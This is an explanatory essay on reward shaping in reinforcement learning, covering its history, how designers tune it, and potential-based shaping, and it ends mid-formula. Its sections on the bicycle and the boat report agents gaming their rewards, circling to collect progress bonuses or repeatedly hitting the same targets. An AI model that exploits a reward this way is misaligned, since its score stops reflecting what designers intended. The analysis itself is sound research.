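# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning: why it is seen as task-specific and whether its strategies can be generalised

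## What reward shaping is and where the idea came from

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. During training, the designer adds extra rewards to the reward for the task, hoping that the program will learn faster. For example, a robot that earns a point for getting out of a maze might also earn a fraction of a point for each step that brings it nearer to the exit. The name comes from animal training. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner used the word "shaping" for leading a dog or a pigeon to a new behaviour by rewarding small steps towards it.

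### Reinforcement learning in brief

Sutton and Barto, in the second edition of the field's standard textbook, describe reinforcement learning as an exchange between an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a number, called the reward, and a new state. The agent isn't told which action was right, so it has to try actions and see what reward follows, sometimes many steps later.

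One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has only two states, high battery and low battery. In either state the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go back to its base and recharge. Each can earns 1 point. If the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot, it loses 3 points. Searching with a high battery leaves it high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α. Searching with a low battery leaves it low with probability β and otherwise runs it flat.

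Those states, actions, probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the state is described, not on the world, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future.

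The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy for the can robot. Learning means improving the policy, and the measure of a policy is the return it brings, which is the sum of all the rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and when γ is close to 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Many tasks break up into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. Each episode ends in a final state, after which the agent starts again.

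The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy, and a value function assigns a value to every state. An action that brings no immediate reward can still lead to a state with a high value. For example, recharging gives the can robot no immediate reward, but with a full battery it can go on to find more cans. Most reinforcement learning algorithms therefore focus on estimating values. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state.

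### Why a rare reward makes learning slow

An agent estimates value from the rewards it has received. This is a problem when rewards are sparse, meaning that the agent receives little or no reward until it succeeds. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot arm that has to reach for an object, grasp it and put it in place, and succeeds only once it has completed the whole sequence.

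Suppose an agent must make ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, and a single wrong choice ends the episode. The reward is 1 for making all ten and 0 otherwise. An agent that picks at random will succeed about once in a million episodes (4 to the power of 10 is 1,048,576). Until then, every episode returns zero, so the agent has no basis in its experience for favouring one action over another. Sutton and Barto describe agents in this position as wandering aimlessly for long periods, and they credit the computer scientist Marvin Minsky with naming this the "plateau problem" in 1961.

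Delayed rewards also make learning harder because an agent that succeeds still has to work out which of its earlier actions deserve the credit. Sutton and Barto recount a case from 2016 in which Reddy, Celani, Sejnowski and Vergassola trained a simulated glider to climb on columns of rising air. The team first rewarded the agent only at the end of each episode, for the height it had gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground. The agent failed to learn on episodes of realistic length, even with eligibility traces, a standard device for passing credit back to earlier actions. Episodes in the team's learning experiments lasted 150 steps of one second each, and at their discount factor of 0.98, a reward on the last step counts for only about a twentieth of its size when discounted back to the first. A reward on every step, calculated from the speed and acceleration of the rising air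 around the glider, worked best. With that reward, learning stabilised after a few hundred episodes.

### What the designer adds

Reward shaping attacks the same problem but leaves the original reward in place. Write R for the task reward, which defines what the agent is meant to achieve, and F for the shaping term, the extra reward. On each step the agent takes action a in state s, arrives in state s′, and receives

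R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′).

In Bahrpeyma's formal version, the designer replaces the original MDP with one that has the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but uses the reward R + F instead of R. The agent trains in the new MDP, and the designer evaluates it in the original. The extra reward is therefore a shaping term and not a new goal. If the maze robot collects twelve points in bonuses for approaching the exit but never leaves the maze, its score is zero.

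Most problems have an obvious natural reward, such as winning or losing for a game and profit for a financial problem, according to the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*. The entry describes shaping as additional reward for progress towards a good solution. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Laud and DeJong, 2002) defines it as an artificial increment to the task reward, positive or negative, that encourages some behaviours and discourages others. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features* (Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto, 2012) explains the benefit in terms of the "reward horizon", the number of correct actions an agent must take before it receives a useful signal. The horizon is ten in the ten-choice task above, and a small bonus after each correct choice would reduce it to one.

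Not every change to a reward is shaping in this sense. The glider team dropped its end-of-episode reward and trained on the air readings instead, though it still measured success by the height gained. Bahrpeyma would class that as reward replacement. The mathematical results about shaping assume a reward of the form R + F, so they do not automatically apply when a designer has dropped R.

Sutton and Barto are wary of adding rewards at all, because they think the reward should convey what the designer wants the agent to achieve, not how to achieve it. They give the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and might learn to capture them even when this loses the game. Something similar happened in a well-known bicycle experiment, where the agent rode in circles to collect rewards for progress. Keeping R and F separate does not prevent such failures, but it makes them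 easy to spot, because the score on R stays low however much shaping reward the agent collects.

### Skinner's dogs and pigeons

Animal trainers faced the plateau problem long before anyone wrote the shaped reward as R + F. A dog that has never touched a cupboard handle with its nose will not earn any food for doing so, however long the trainer waits. In his 1951 *Scientific American* article *How to Teach Animals*, Skinner explained to readers how to get round this at home.

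The trainer first needs a signal that the dog has learned to connect with food, such as the click of a toy cricket, because tossing food is too slow and a reward that comes even one second late loses much of its effect. If the dog sits still, the trainer clicks for any movement. Once the dog is moving about, the trainer clicks only when it turns towards the cupboard, and then only when it moves closer. Finally, the trainer clicks only for movements that bring the dog's nose near the handle, until the dog touches it. Skinner reckoned that even a beginner would usually need no more than five minutes.

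Psychologists call this procedure the differential reinforcement of successive approximations. The reinforcement is the reward, which is differential because only some responses earn it, and the successive approximations are the stages on the way to the target behaviour. The trainer has to set each stage by watching what the animal already does. In another of Skinner's exercises, the trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall, clicks whenever the dog's head rises above it, and moves to a slightly higher line once the dog often clears the old one. A trainer who holds back the reward for too long may find that the dog stops facing the cupboard, and then has to recover that behaviour before asking for more.

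Peterson (2001), in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, found that the rats in Skinner's lever-pressing work of the 1930s had learned from an automatic apparatus, without anyone shaping them by hand. In 1943, on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill, Skinner and two students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, made the first real attempt at shaping by hand, teaching a pigeon to knock a small wooden ball down a miniature bowling alley. "The result amazed us", Skinner wrote in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (2022). Breland gave up a promising career in psychology to train animals commercially. The word "shaping" first appeared in print in the 1951 article, and Peterson thinks Skinner had probably never trained a dog this way when he wrote it.

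A journalist from *LOOK* magazine soon tested Skinner by bringing him a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asking him to make her run up the wall. Skinner taped stripes to the wall, rewarded jumps towards higher and higher stripes, and had her running up it within twenty minutes. Peterson rightly adds that this was partly luck. Dalmatians like to jump, and the stripes, which Skinner had put up only to guide his own eye, probably gave Agnes something to aim at.

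*Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* (Fernandez, 2020) describes how a trainer taught Fauna, a ewe who avoided people and would not eat in front of them, to let him brush her. Food was no use at first, so he rewarded her for coming closer by clicking and then walking away, because she wanted him to leave. He switched to food once she would eat in his presence. He then tried to go straight from having her stand within a metre and a half of him to having her eat from his hand. This failed in two consecutive sessions, so he went back to raising the requirement one step at a time. By the end of 99 sessions, Fauna accepted the brush in 29 of her last 30 trials. Fernandez remarks that many people regard shaping as more of an art than a science, although behaviour analysts have tried to replace the trainer's judgement with formulas such as the percentile schedule, which sets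 the requirement from the animal's recent responses.

### One word for two methods

Machine learning researchers borrowed the word for several things, and Konidaris and colleagues identify two that matter for speeding up learning. One is a graded series of tasks, in which the designer starts the agent on an easy version and gradually makes it harder, so that what the agent learns at each stage helps with the next. Sutton and Barto cite their 1985 work with Selfridge, which used shaping in much this way on pole-balancing, where the agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright. The other is adding to the reward, giving R + F, which provides the agent with more feedback along the way without changing the task's difficulty.

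Konidaris and colleagues consider the graded series closer to what psychologists originally meant by shaping. Sutton and Barto likewise note that the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, the starting point for most of the theory of added rewards, uses the word in a somewhat different sense from Skinner's. Neither approach matches Skinner's exactly. He never moved the cupboard or made the handle easier to reach, but changed what earned a click, which makes his method look rather like an added reward. However, he stopped rewarding each stage once the dog had mastered it, whereas a fixed shaping term gives the same reward for the same step throughout training.

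Sutton and Barto's explanation of why Skinner's technique works suggests why that difference might matter. They argue that the problem comes from both the sparse reward and the agent's current policy, which keeps the agent away from the states where the reward is. A trainer who adjusts the reward to what the learner can do now ensures that the learner can always reach some of it.

A series of tasks of rising difficulty is now usually called curriculum learning, and "reward shaping" mostly means the added reward. Both are still ways of training a learner, as in the example of the dog and the cupboard. Konidaris and colleagues write in a footnote that shaping in its original sense is "a training technique, not a learning mechanism". The dog learns by the same process whether or not its trainer is good at shaping, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates its values in the same way whatever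 the designer has put into F. The knowledge of which steps lead towards the goal has to come from somewhere else, in the simplest case from the designer.

That knowledge can take several forms. A shaping function is a rule that assigns an extra reward to each step, such as "Add 0.1 whenever the robot gets closer to the exit in the north-east corner". That rule is useless in a maze with its exit in the south. A shaping strategy is the idea behind the function, such as "Reward nearness to the goal", and it at least makes sense in any maze. There may also be a procedure that produces shaping functions, such as a program that derives one from experience with earlier mazes.

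The question is whether any of these can carry over to tasks the designer did not have in mind, or whether someone has to redo the work for every new task. A related question is whether a shaping rule would transfer to more tasks if it depended on what the learner had already experienced and changed during training, as Skinner's did with his dog.

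## Why shaping is seen as hand-made for a single task

Researchers often write as if reward shaping were task-specific by definition. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, say that shaping "aims to design task-specific rewards towards known optimal behaviours" and typically requires domain knowledge. They contrast it with intrinsic rewards, which the learning system generates itself, for example when it meets something new, and which are not specific to a domain. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, make the same distinction more cautiously, calling shaping "often more task-specific". Zou, Ren and colleagues, in *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning*, say that designing shaping rewards becomes even more difficult when there are several tasks to solve, because the designer has to write a different shaping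 function for each one or come up with a general function, which is presumably harder.

Some of this is a matter of labels. If researchers call an extra reward "intrinsic motivation" whenever it works in many domains, then the rewards that still go by the name of "shaping" will mostly be the task-specific ones. All three papers also go on to propose something more general, so their authors had a reason to stress how laborious the usual approach is. But the reputation isn't only a matter of labels. The reasons behind it fit together into an argument with four premises:

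1. A shaping function is useful only if it says where value lies in the task.
2. That knowledge comes from a designer, who writes it in the task's own variables, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane.
3. Those variables do not carry over to the next task.
4. Agents exploit small errors in a reward, so each new design needs its own testing.

If all of this is true, someone has to redo the work for every task.

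### Does useful shaping have to describe the task?

The ideal shaping function would encode information about the task. Zou and colleagues prove that if the designer builds it from the optimal value of each state, the best action in every state earns zero on average and every other action earns less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. But a designer who knows these values has already solved much of the task.

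Real shaping functions are much cruder, and some extra rewards help without encoding where the goal is. Lidayan and colleagues sort extra rewards by the kind of value they signal. A bonus for being near the goal, or for keeping the ball in robot football, signals that some situations are better than others. A bonus for visiting rarely seen states, or for observations the agent failed to predict, signals only that there is something left to learn, so a designer can add it to a maze without knowing the layout.

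These more general bonuses can also fail. An agent rewarded for unpredictable observations can get stuck watching a television that changes channels at random, while one rewarded for accurate predictions may sit in front of a blank wall. Both collect the bonus without getting any closer to what the task rewards. The premise is therefore too strong, since the designer doesn't need to know where the value is. But it seems right that the bonus has to line up with that value reasonably well, and whether it does depends on the task.

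### Rewards written in the language of the road

In autonomous driving, designers write what they know about driving into the reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train simulated or real cars. They were confident that 13 used shaping and thought another two arguably did. Designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles and steering straight, and one team penalised changing lanes.

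All of these are rules of thumb about roads, and they are wrong in some cases. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, sets out four published driving rewards term by term:

| Driving problem | Terms | What earns or costs reward |
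|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | 3 | −0.01 per step; −10 for a collision; +1 for reaching the other side |
| Choosing speed and lane (2019) | 4 | 0 to +1 for speed between 40 and 80 km/h; −10 for a collision; +0.5 for overtaking; −0.25 for changing lane |
| Driving through a simulated town (2017) | 5 | Weighted changes in distance along the route, speed, collision damage, overlap with the pavement and overlap with the oncoming lane |
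| Planning manoeuvres in traffic (2020) | 7 | At the end of a drive: +100 for the goal, −50 for a collision or running out of time, −10 for running a red light, −1 for being in the wrong lane. On other steps: terms for keeping to the desired speed, distance travelled and distance from other vehicles |

All four designers were working on related driving problems, and all penalised collisions and rewarded some form of progress, but the sizes they chose varied widely. The collision penalty is ten times the reward for success in the intersection problem, but only half the reward for success in the 2020 paper. A designer who starts on a fifth driving problem can borrow the idea of a collision penalty, but will probably have to work out its size again.

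Robotics looks much the same. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, ran experiments on 29 simulated robot tasks from two standard benchmarks, 9 from one and 20 from the other. Each task has a simple task reward, such as 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and also a denser "heuristic" reward that people wrote to help the robot learn. Lee and colleagues call these reward functions "heavily engineered". Someone who combines the two usually has to choose a weight, λ, for the heuristic reward:

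task reward + λ × heuristic reward

With a badly chosen λ, the robot may pursue the heuristic reward and neglect the task. Finding a good value often requires many training runs, which Lee and colleagues describe as tedious and computationally intensive. They also asked non-experts to design rewards for simulated robots. These rewards were worse than the experts', and the standard learning algorithm often failed with them.

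Designers usually supply the knowledge and write it in terms specific to the task. They don't have to, since a program could also derive a shaping function from experience with other tasks, as Zou and colleagues' method does.

### When only the layout changes

A shaping rule about lane markings can't be used to train a robot hand, but many tasks belong to families that share variables. Zou and colleagues mention mazes with different walls, robot hands of different sizes, and different maps in a strategy game. If differences in variables were the main obstacle to reuse, a shaping function written for one task in a family should work for the others.

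Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, in an experiment they designed to study something broader. They used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. The agent is hungry on any step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty.

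Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, had an hour to train the best agent they could. They chose the learning algorithm, its settings and the four rewards the agent would get when it was both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. Hunger and thirst have the same meaning wherever the food and water are.

The team then checked whether the best behaviour under each participant's reward was also the best behaviour for the task. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did. One participant's reward gave the agent 0.5 points for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 point for being neither. This works when the food is close, but when it is far away, the best policy under that reward is to stay hungry but not thirsty and ignore the food. The variables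 carried over between layouts, but the reward values suited only some of them.

Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants made the same mistake of ranking the four conditions by how good each seemed and assigning rewards to match. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, −1 for being both, which they considered worst, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. But an agent adds up its rewards over time. It can get 0.3 repeatedly by standing at the water and drinking, whereas a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step. The best policy under this reward is therefore to drink forever. Only 30% of participants remarked on how rewards accumulate.

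The study has limits. It used one toy problem, gave participants only an hour, and had them write a complete reward function rather than a separate shaping term added to the task reward. However, 97% of them shaped the reward even though every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain task reward.

The claim that variables do not carry over therefore seems the weakest part of the argument. Variables do carry over within many families of tasks, though not between tasks as different as driving and grasping. The balance between the rewards is what fails to carry over within a family.

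### The bicycle and the boat

The best-known example of an agent exploiting an error in shaping comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. The agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. At first, it earned a reward whenever it headed for the goal, with no penalty for turning away. According to the passage reproduced by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle where it headed for the goal and was not penalised on the rest.

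In Klassen's simplified numerical version, the bicycle moves along a line of positions, each move costs 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward is now worth 2 points and a move back costs 1, so a bicycle that keeps going forward and back gains 1 point on each round trip. Without discounting or a time limit, the total from these trips eventually exceeds any fixed reward for arriving.

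The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 points for each move in the wrong direction, so that a round trip loses 2 points, as it did before shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this idea into a general guarantee in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. However, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful robotics work still uses simpler shaping rewards that lack this guarantee.

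OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

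It is less clear that the boat race is a case of shaping. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That makes sense if the real task is to finish the race, but Clark and Amodei didn't add the points to a reward for finishing. They trained the agent on the game's own score, which is closer to what Bahrpeyma calls reward replacement, and nobody had written that score by hand to help a program learn. The boat is good evidence that an agent will exploit a gap between the reward and the intention behind it, but it is little evidence on whether shaping in particular has to be redone for each task. The bicycle is the better example because there the designers added a reward for progress and the agent exploited it.

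### Testing by trial and error

Designers usually find and fix mistakes like these by training an agent, watching what it does, adjusting the reward and training again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. Knox and colleagues asked the teams behind ten of the driving papers about their methods, and all eight teams that described how they arrived at their rewards had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error is why they found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, since a designer who sees a car going in circles will change the reward.

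Less obvious problems can remain after this process. One team in the review rewarded a simulated racing car for staying near the centre of the track, and noted that this kept it from finding the best racing line.

Knox and colleagues also compared an imaginary car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the car to stay parked. But suppose the car earns 1 point for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for a crash. If it covers four stretches and then crashes, it ends up with 3 points, while the parked car has none. Of the nine published rewards that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would earn more on average than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American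 drivers aged 16 and 17.

A crash penalty that is too small is a fault in the task reward, so shaping isn't the only thing to blame here. But the two were hard to tell apart. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight papers that used shaping, and none explicitly separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping might change the best policy. Readers of those papers would struggle to tell whether a car drove badly because it had failed to learn its reward or because it had learned to maximise a flawed one.

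Another weakness of trial and error is that the designer tests each reward with a particular learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward that works well with one set-up also works well with another. They took 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, leaving out some that were obviously wrong, and trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm. They ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the real task, then changed one setting and ranked them again.

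The correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's τ_b) would be 1 if the setting made no difference and 0 if the rankings were unrelated. Changing the discount factor gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, though the discount factor is formally part of the task, so changing it arguably changes the problem. The learning rate is not part of the task, since it only controls how far the agent adjusts its estimates after each experience, and changing it still gave a correlation of just 0.11.

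Changing the whole algorithm had similar effects. Booth and colleagues tested 107 reward functions written by participants in their study with Q-learning and three deep learning algorithms. The correlations ran from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward function averaged about 232,000 points over training with the DDQN algorithm but only 107 with A2C. The gap was smaller when they repeated the comparison with 30 new agents per algorithm, but still statistically significant.

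Something similar happened to the people in the study. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had already tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues count this as overfitting, meaning that the reward was fitted too closely to one set-up. That is a little harsh, because participants had to submit a reward, an algorithm and its settings as a package, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents, so it was reasonable to fit the parts to each other. But those rewards could work poorly with a different algorithm.

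The need to test each design is the strongest of the four premises. A bicycle example, a set of driving papers and a controlled experiment support it, and it doesn't depend on whether two tasks share variables. The premise as usually stated is, if anything, too weak, because a shaping function may need new tests even when the task stays the same and the algorithm changes.

Testing a reward function is also hard to automate. Knox and colleagues offer eight sanity checks that apply to any reward function, such as looking for pairs of outcomes that the reward ranks in the wrong order. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from these checks, and notes that some of them are impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

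### Function, strategy and procedure

The argument concludes that someone has to redo the shaping for every task. "The shaping" could mean the shaping function, the strategy behind it or the procedure that produces it. Each of these could be task-specific, but the evidence is different for each, so whether the conclusion is right depends on which one is meant.

Shaping's reputation as hand-made for a single task is most accurate for the shaping function, with its particular terms and weights. A function can fail when an agent's food moves to the opposite corner or when someone changes the learning rate, so expecting it to work in a new domain would be optimistic.

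Shaping strategies carry over to new tasks more easily than specific reward functions do. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded progress towards a goal, as did several of the driving teams. That strategy was sound in the bicycle experiment, but the reward function was faulty because it rewarded progress without penalising retreat. The advice to penalise retreat as well applies to other tasks. Randløv and Alstrøm were themselves aiming at something general. Their abstract describes the reinforcement function as "independent of the task the agent tries to learn to solve", even though the experiment is now the standard cautionary example of task-specific shaping.

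But a strategy such as "reward progress" doesn't specify how to measure progress or how to weigh it against a collision, and designers spend their time tuning these details. A general strategy can also be bad. Anyone could rank situations by how good they seem and reward them accordingly in any task, but this method misled many of Booth and colleagues' participants.

Trial and error is about as general as a procedure can be, and designers use it for cars, robots and grid worlds. But a person has to do the work each time, and the resulting reward may suit only the set-up they tested. A program might do the same job with less human effort. In 2016, Clark and Amodei at OpenAI suggested that a system trained on many racing games could infer that the goal is to finish the race. They also warned that a system trained on games where leaving the road brings only a small penalty might assume the same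 in a setting where leaving the road is dangerous.

Zou and colleagues describe a choice between designing a new shaping function for every task and using one function for all of them. The choice is hard mainly because a person has to write the functions. If a program could write them and check each one against the task reward, needing a separate function for every task would matter much less.

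## Potential-based shaping: a general guarantee without general content

A person or program that writes shaping functions for many tasks has to make sure that the extra rewards don't change what the agent ends up doing. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that in any task, if the shaping term has a certain form, the behaviour that is best with shaping is also best without it. This property, called policy invariance, rules out failures like the circling bicycle before any training starts.

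The designer first chooses a potential function, Φ, which gives each state a score for how promising it is. The shaping term for a step from state s to state s′ is the discounted new score minus the old one:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Researchers call this potential-based shaping. An agent earns a reward when it moves to a much more promising state and receives a penalty when it moves back. The proof puts almost no restriction on the scores, so the guarantee would hold even if the designer picked them at random.

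### Why the extra rewards cancel out

The name comes from physics. The potential energy a walker gains on a hill depends on where the walk starts and ends, not on the path between. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that shaping rewards of this form behave the same way.

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Each reward counts for γ times as much as it would have one step earlier, so the shaping rewards add up to

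[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every other term in the middle. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum. If the task goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same amount from shaping, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, which is useful because in practice agents often don't reach the best policy.

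When episodes end, the first term doesn't shrink to zero, and the agent's choices can affect it. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.9 and a starting potential of 0, the shaped reward is 109 for entering the rewarding state and 900 for entering the other, so shaping changes the best policy.

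Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but the same problem can then arise one step before the end. The solution is to set the potential to zero in whichever state an episode ends. The shaping reward on the last step then cancels whatever the agent had gained or lost by moving between states with different potentials. The same rule applies when an episode ends because time runs out. A state that ends one episode can keep its usual potential in episodes that don't end there.

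### A corridor with five positions

Suppose an agent is in a corridor with positions numbered 0 to 4. It earns 1 point for reaching position 4, which ends the episode, and there is no other task reward. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent starts at position 2, so it can reach the goal in two steps, and the point it earns on the second step is worth 0.9 at the start.

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for each step towards the goal, with no penalty for stepping back. Walking straight to the goal from 2 is now worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.47. If the agent instead steps back and forth between 2 and 3 for ever, it earns 0.3 on every other step, for a total of 0.3 / (1 − 0.81) = 1.58, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

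Suppose the designer instead uses a potential Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal, so that positions 0 to 4 have potentials of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. The step from 2 to 3 earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and the step from 3 to the goal earns 1. Together they are worth 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.0. The step back from 3 to 2 earns −0.8, so a round trip is worth 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38. Repeating the round trip for ever is worth 0.38 / 0.19 = 2.0, the same as going to the goal.

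| Plan, starting from position 2 | Task reward only | With 0.3 per step towards the goal | With Φ = −distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.90 | 1.47 | 2.90 |
| Step between 2 and 3 for ever | 0 | 1.58 | 2.00 |

The potential adds exactly 2.0 to both plans, so the gap between them is still 0.9.

The round trip still earns a little shaping reward. People sometimes explain the theorem by saying that a loop can't earn any, but Bahrpeyma corrects this: an agent can earn some by looping, but no more in total than by following any other policy. In the corridor, an agent that goes straight to the goal collects 2.0 in two steps, while one that loops would need infinitely many steps to collect the same amount.

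### What it means for the form to be necessary

Other kinds of bonus can be harmless too. In this corridor, a bonus of 0.2 per step towards the goal would have been harmless, because from position 3, stepping into the goal would be worth 1.2 and walking back and forth for ever about 0.95. But suppose the goal is behind a sticky door that opens on only one try in four. The best plan for the task is still to keep trying, but with the bonus that is worth only about 0.92, so the agent does better by walking back and forth for 0.95.

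The same bonus is therefore safe in one corridor and unsafe in another, whereas a potential-based term would be safe in both. Ng and colleagues proved that for any shaping term that isn't potential-based, there are some transition probabilities and a task reward for which the policy that maximises the shaped reward is suboptimal for the original task. Their abstract qualifies this with "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

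As Bahrpeyma notes, the theorem does not imply that all useful shaping has to be potential-based, though people sometimes read it that way. A designer who knows the task well can use other forms safely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

The original proof assumed that the designer knew nothing about how the world works, so an action might take the agent from any state to any other. Real designers usually know more. In a grid world, for example, they know the agent can't jump from one corner to another, even if they don't know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues showed that potential-based shaping is often still the only safe form in such cases. Their main condition is that if the agent could move from one state to either of two others, it might have a different action for each.

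Someone who wants to reuse one shaping term across a whole family of mazes, with unknown walls and possibly different rewards, is in roughly the position that Jenner and colleagues describe, so the potential-based form is close to a requirement for them.

### When the goal moves

Suppose the goal in the corridor moves from position 4 to position 0, but the designer keeps the old potential. Position 0 still has a score of −4 because it was the furthest point from the old goal. The designer must change this score to zero because the episode now ends there. Otherwise, walking to the new goal would be worth −0.34, and stepping between 2 and 3 forever would be worth 2.0.

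With the change, the guarantee holds again. The step from 2 to 1 has a shaping reward of −0.7, and the step from 1 to the new goal has one of 3, so together they are worth −0.7 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.0. Adding the task reward gives 2.9, as before, and stepping between 2 and 3 is still worth 2.0.

But the agent doesn't have these totals when it starts. At position 2, a step towards the new goal gives a reward of -0.7 and a step away from it gives 1.1. The large reward that makes up for this comes only on the last step, which the agent may not take for a long time. The old potential doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it steers the agent away from the new goal.

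Policy invariance guarantees that shaping does not change which policies are best, but it does not limit how long the agent takes to find them. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, because it can draw exploration away from the useful parts of the task.

### Where a good potential comes from

The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, often written V*, which underlies Zou and colleagues' result. With the goal at position 4, positions 0 to 3 have optimal values of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the designer uses these as scores, each step towards the goal brings a total reward of zero, while a step away from it, such as from 2 to 1, brings -0.171.

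With the goal at position 0, the same definition gives the opposite scores. The instruction "use the optimal value function" is general, but the function is specific to one task. The formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) works for any task because it contains no information about where the reward is, all of which has to come from Φ.

Designers therefore have to approximate. Klassen describes two approximations that Ng and colleagues tried, the first based on distance. An agent had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one, and it lost 1 point for each step. Its moves went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Ng and colleagues reasoned that each attempted move would bring the agent about 0.8 squares closer to the goal, so they estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal, divided by 0.8. Agents with this potential learned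 faster than agents without shaping. Half the potential also sped up learning, so the estimate didn't have to be accurate.

The second experiment used subgoals. The agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal, which made five stages. If it had collected n flags, its potential was

Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

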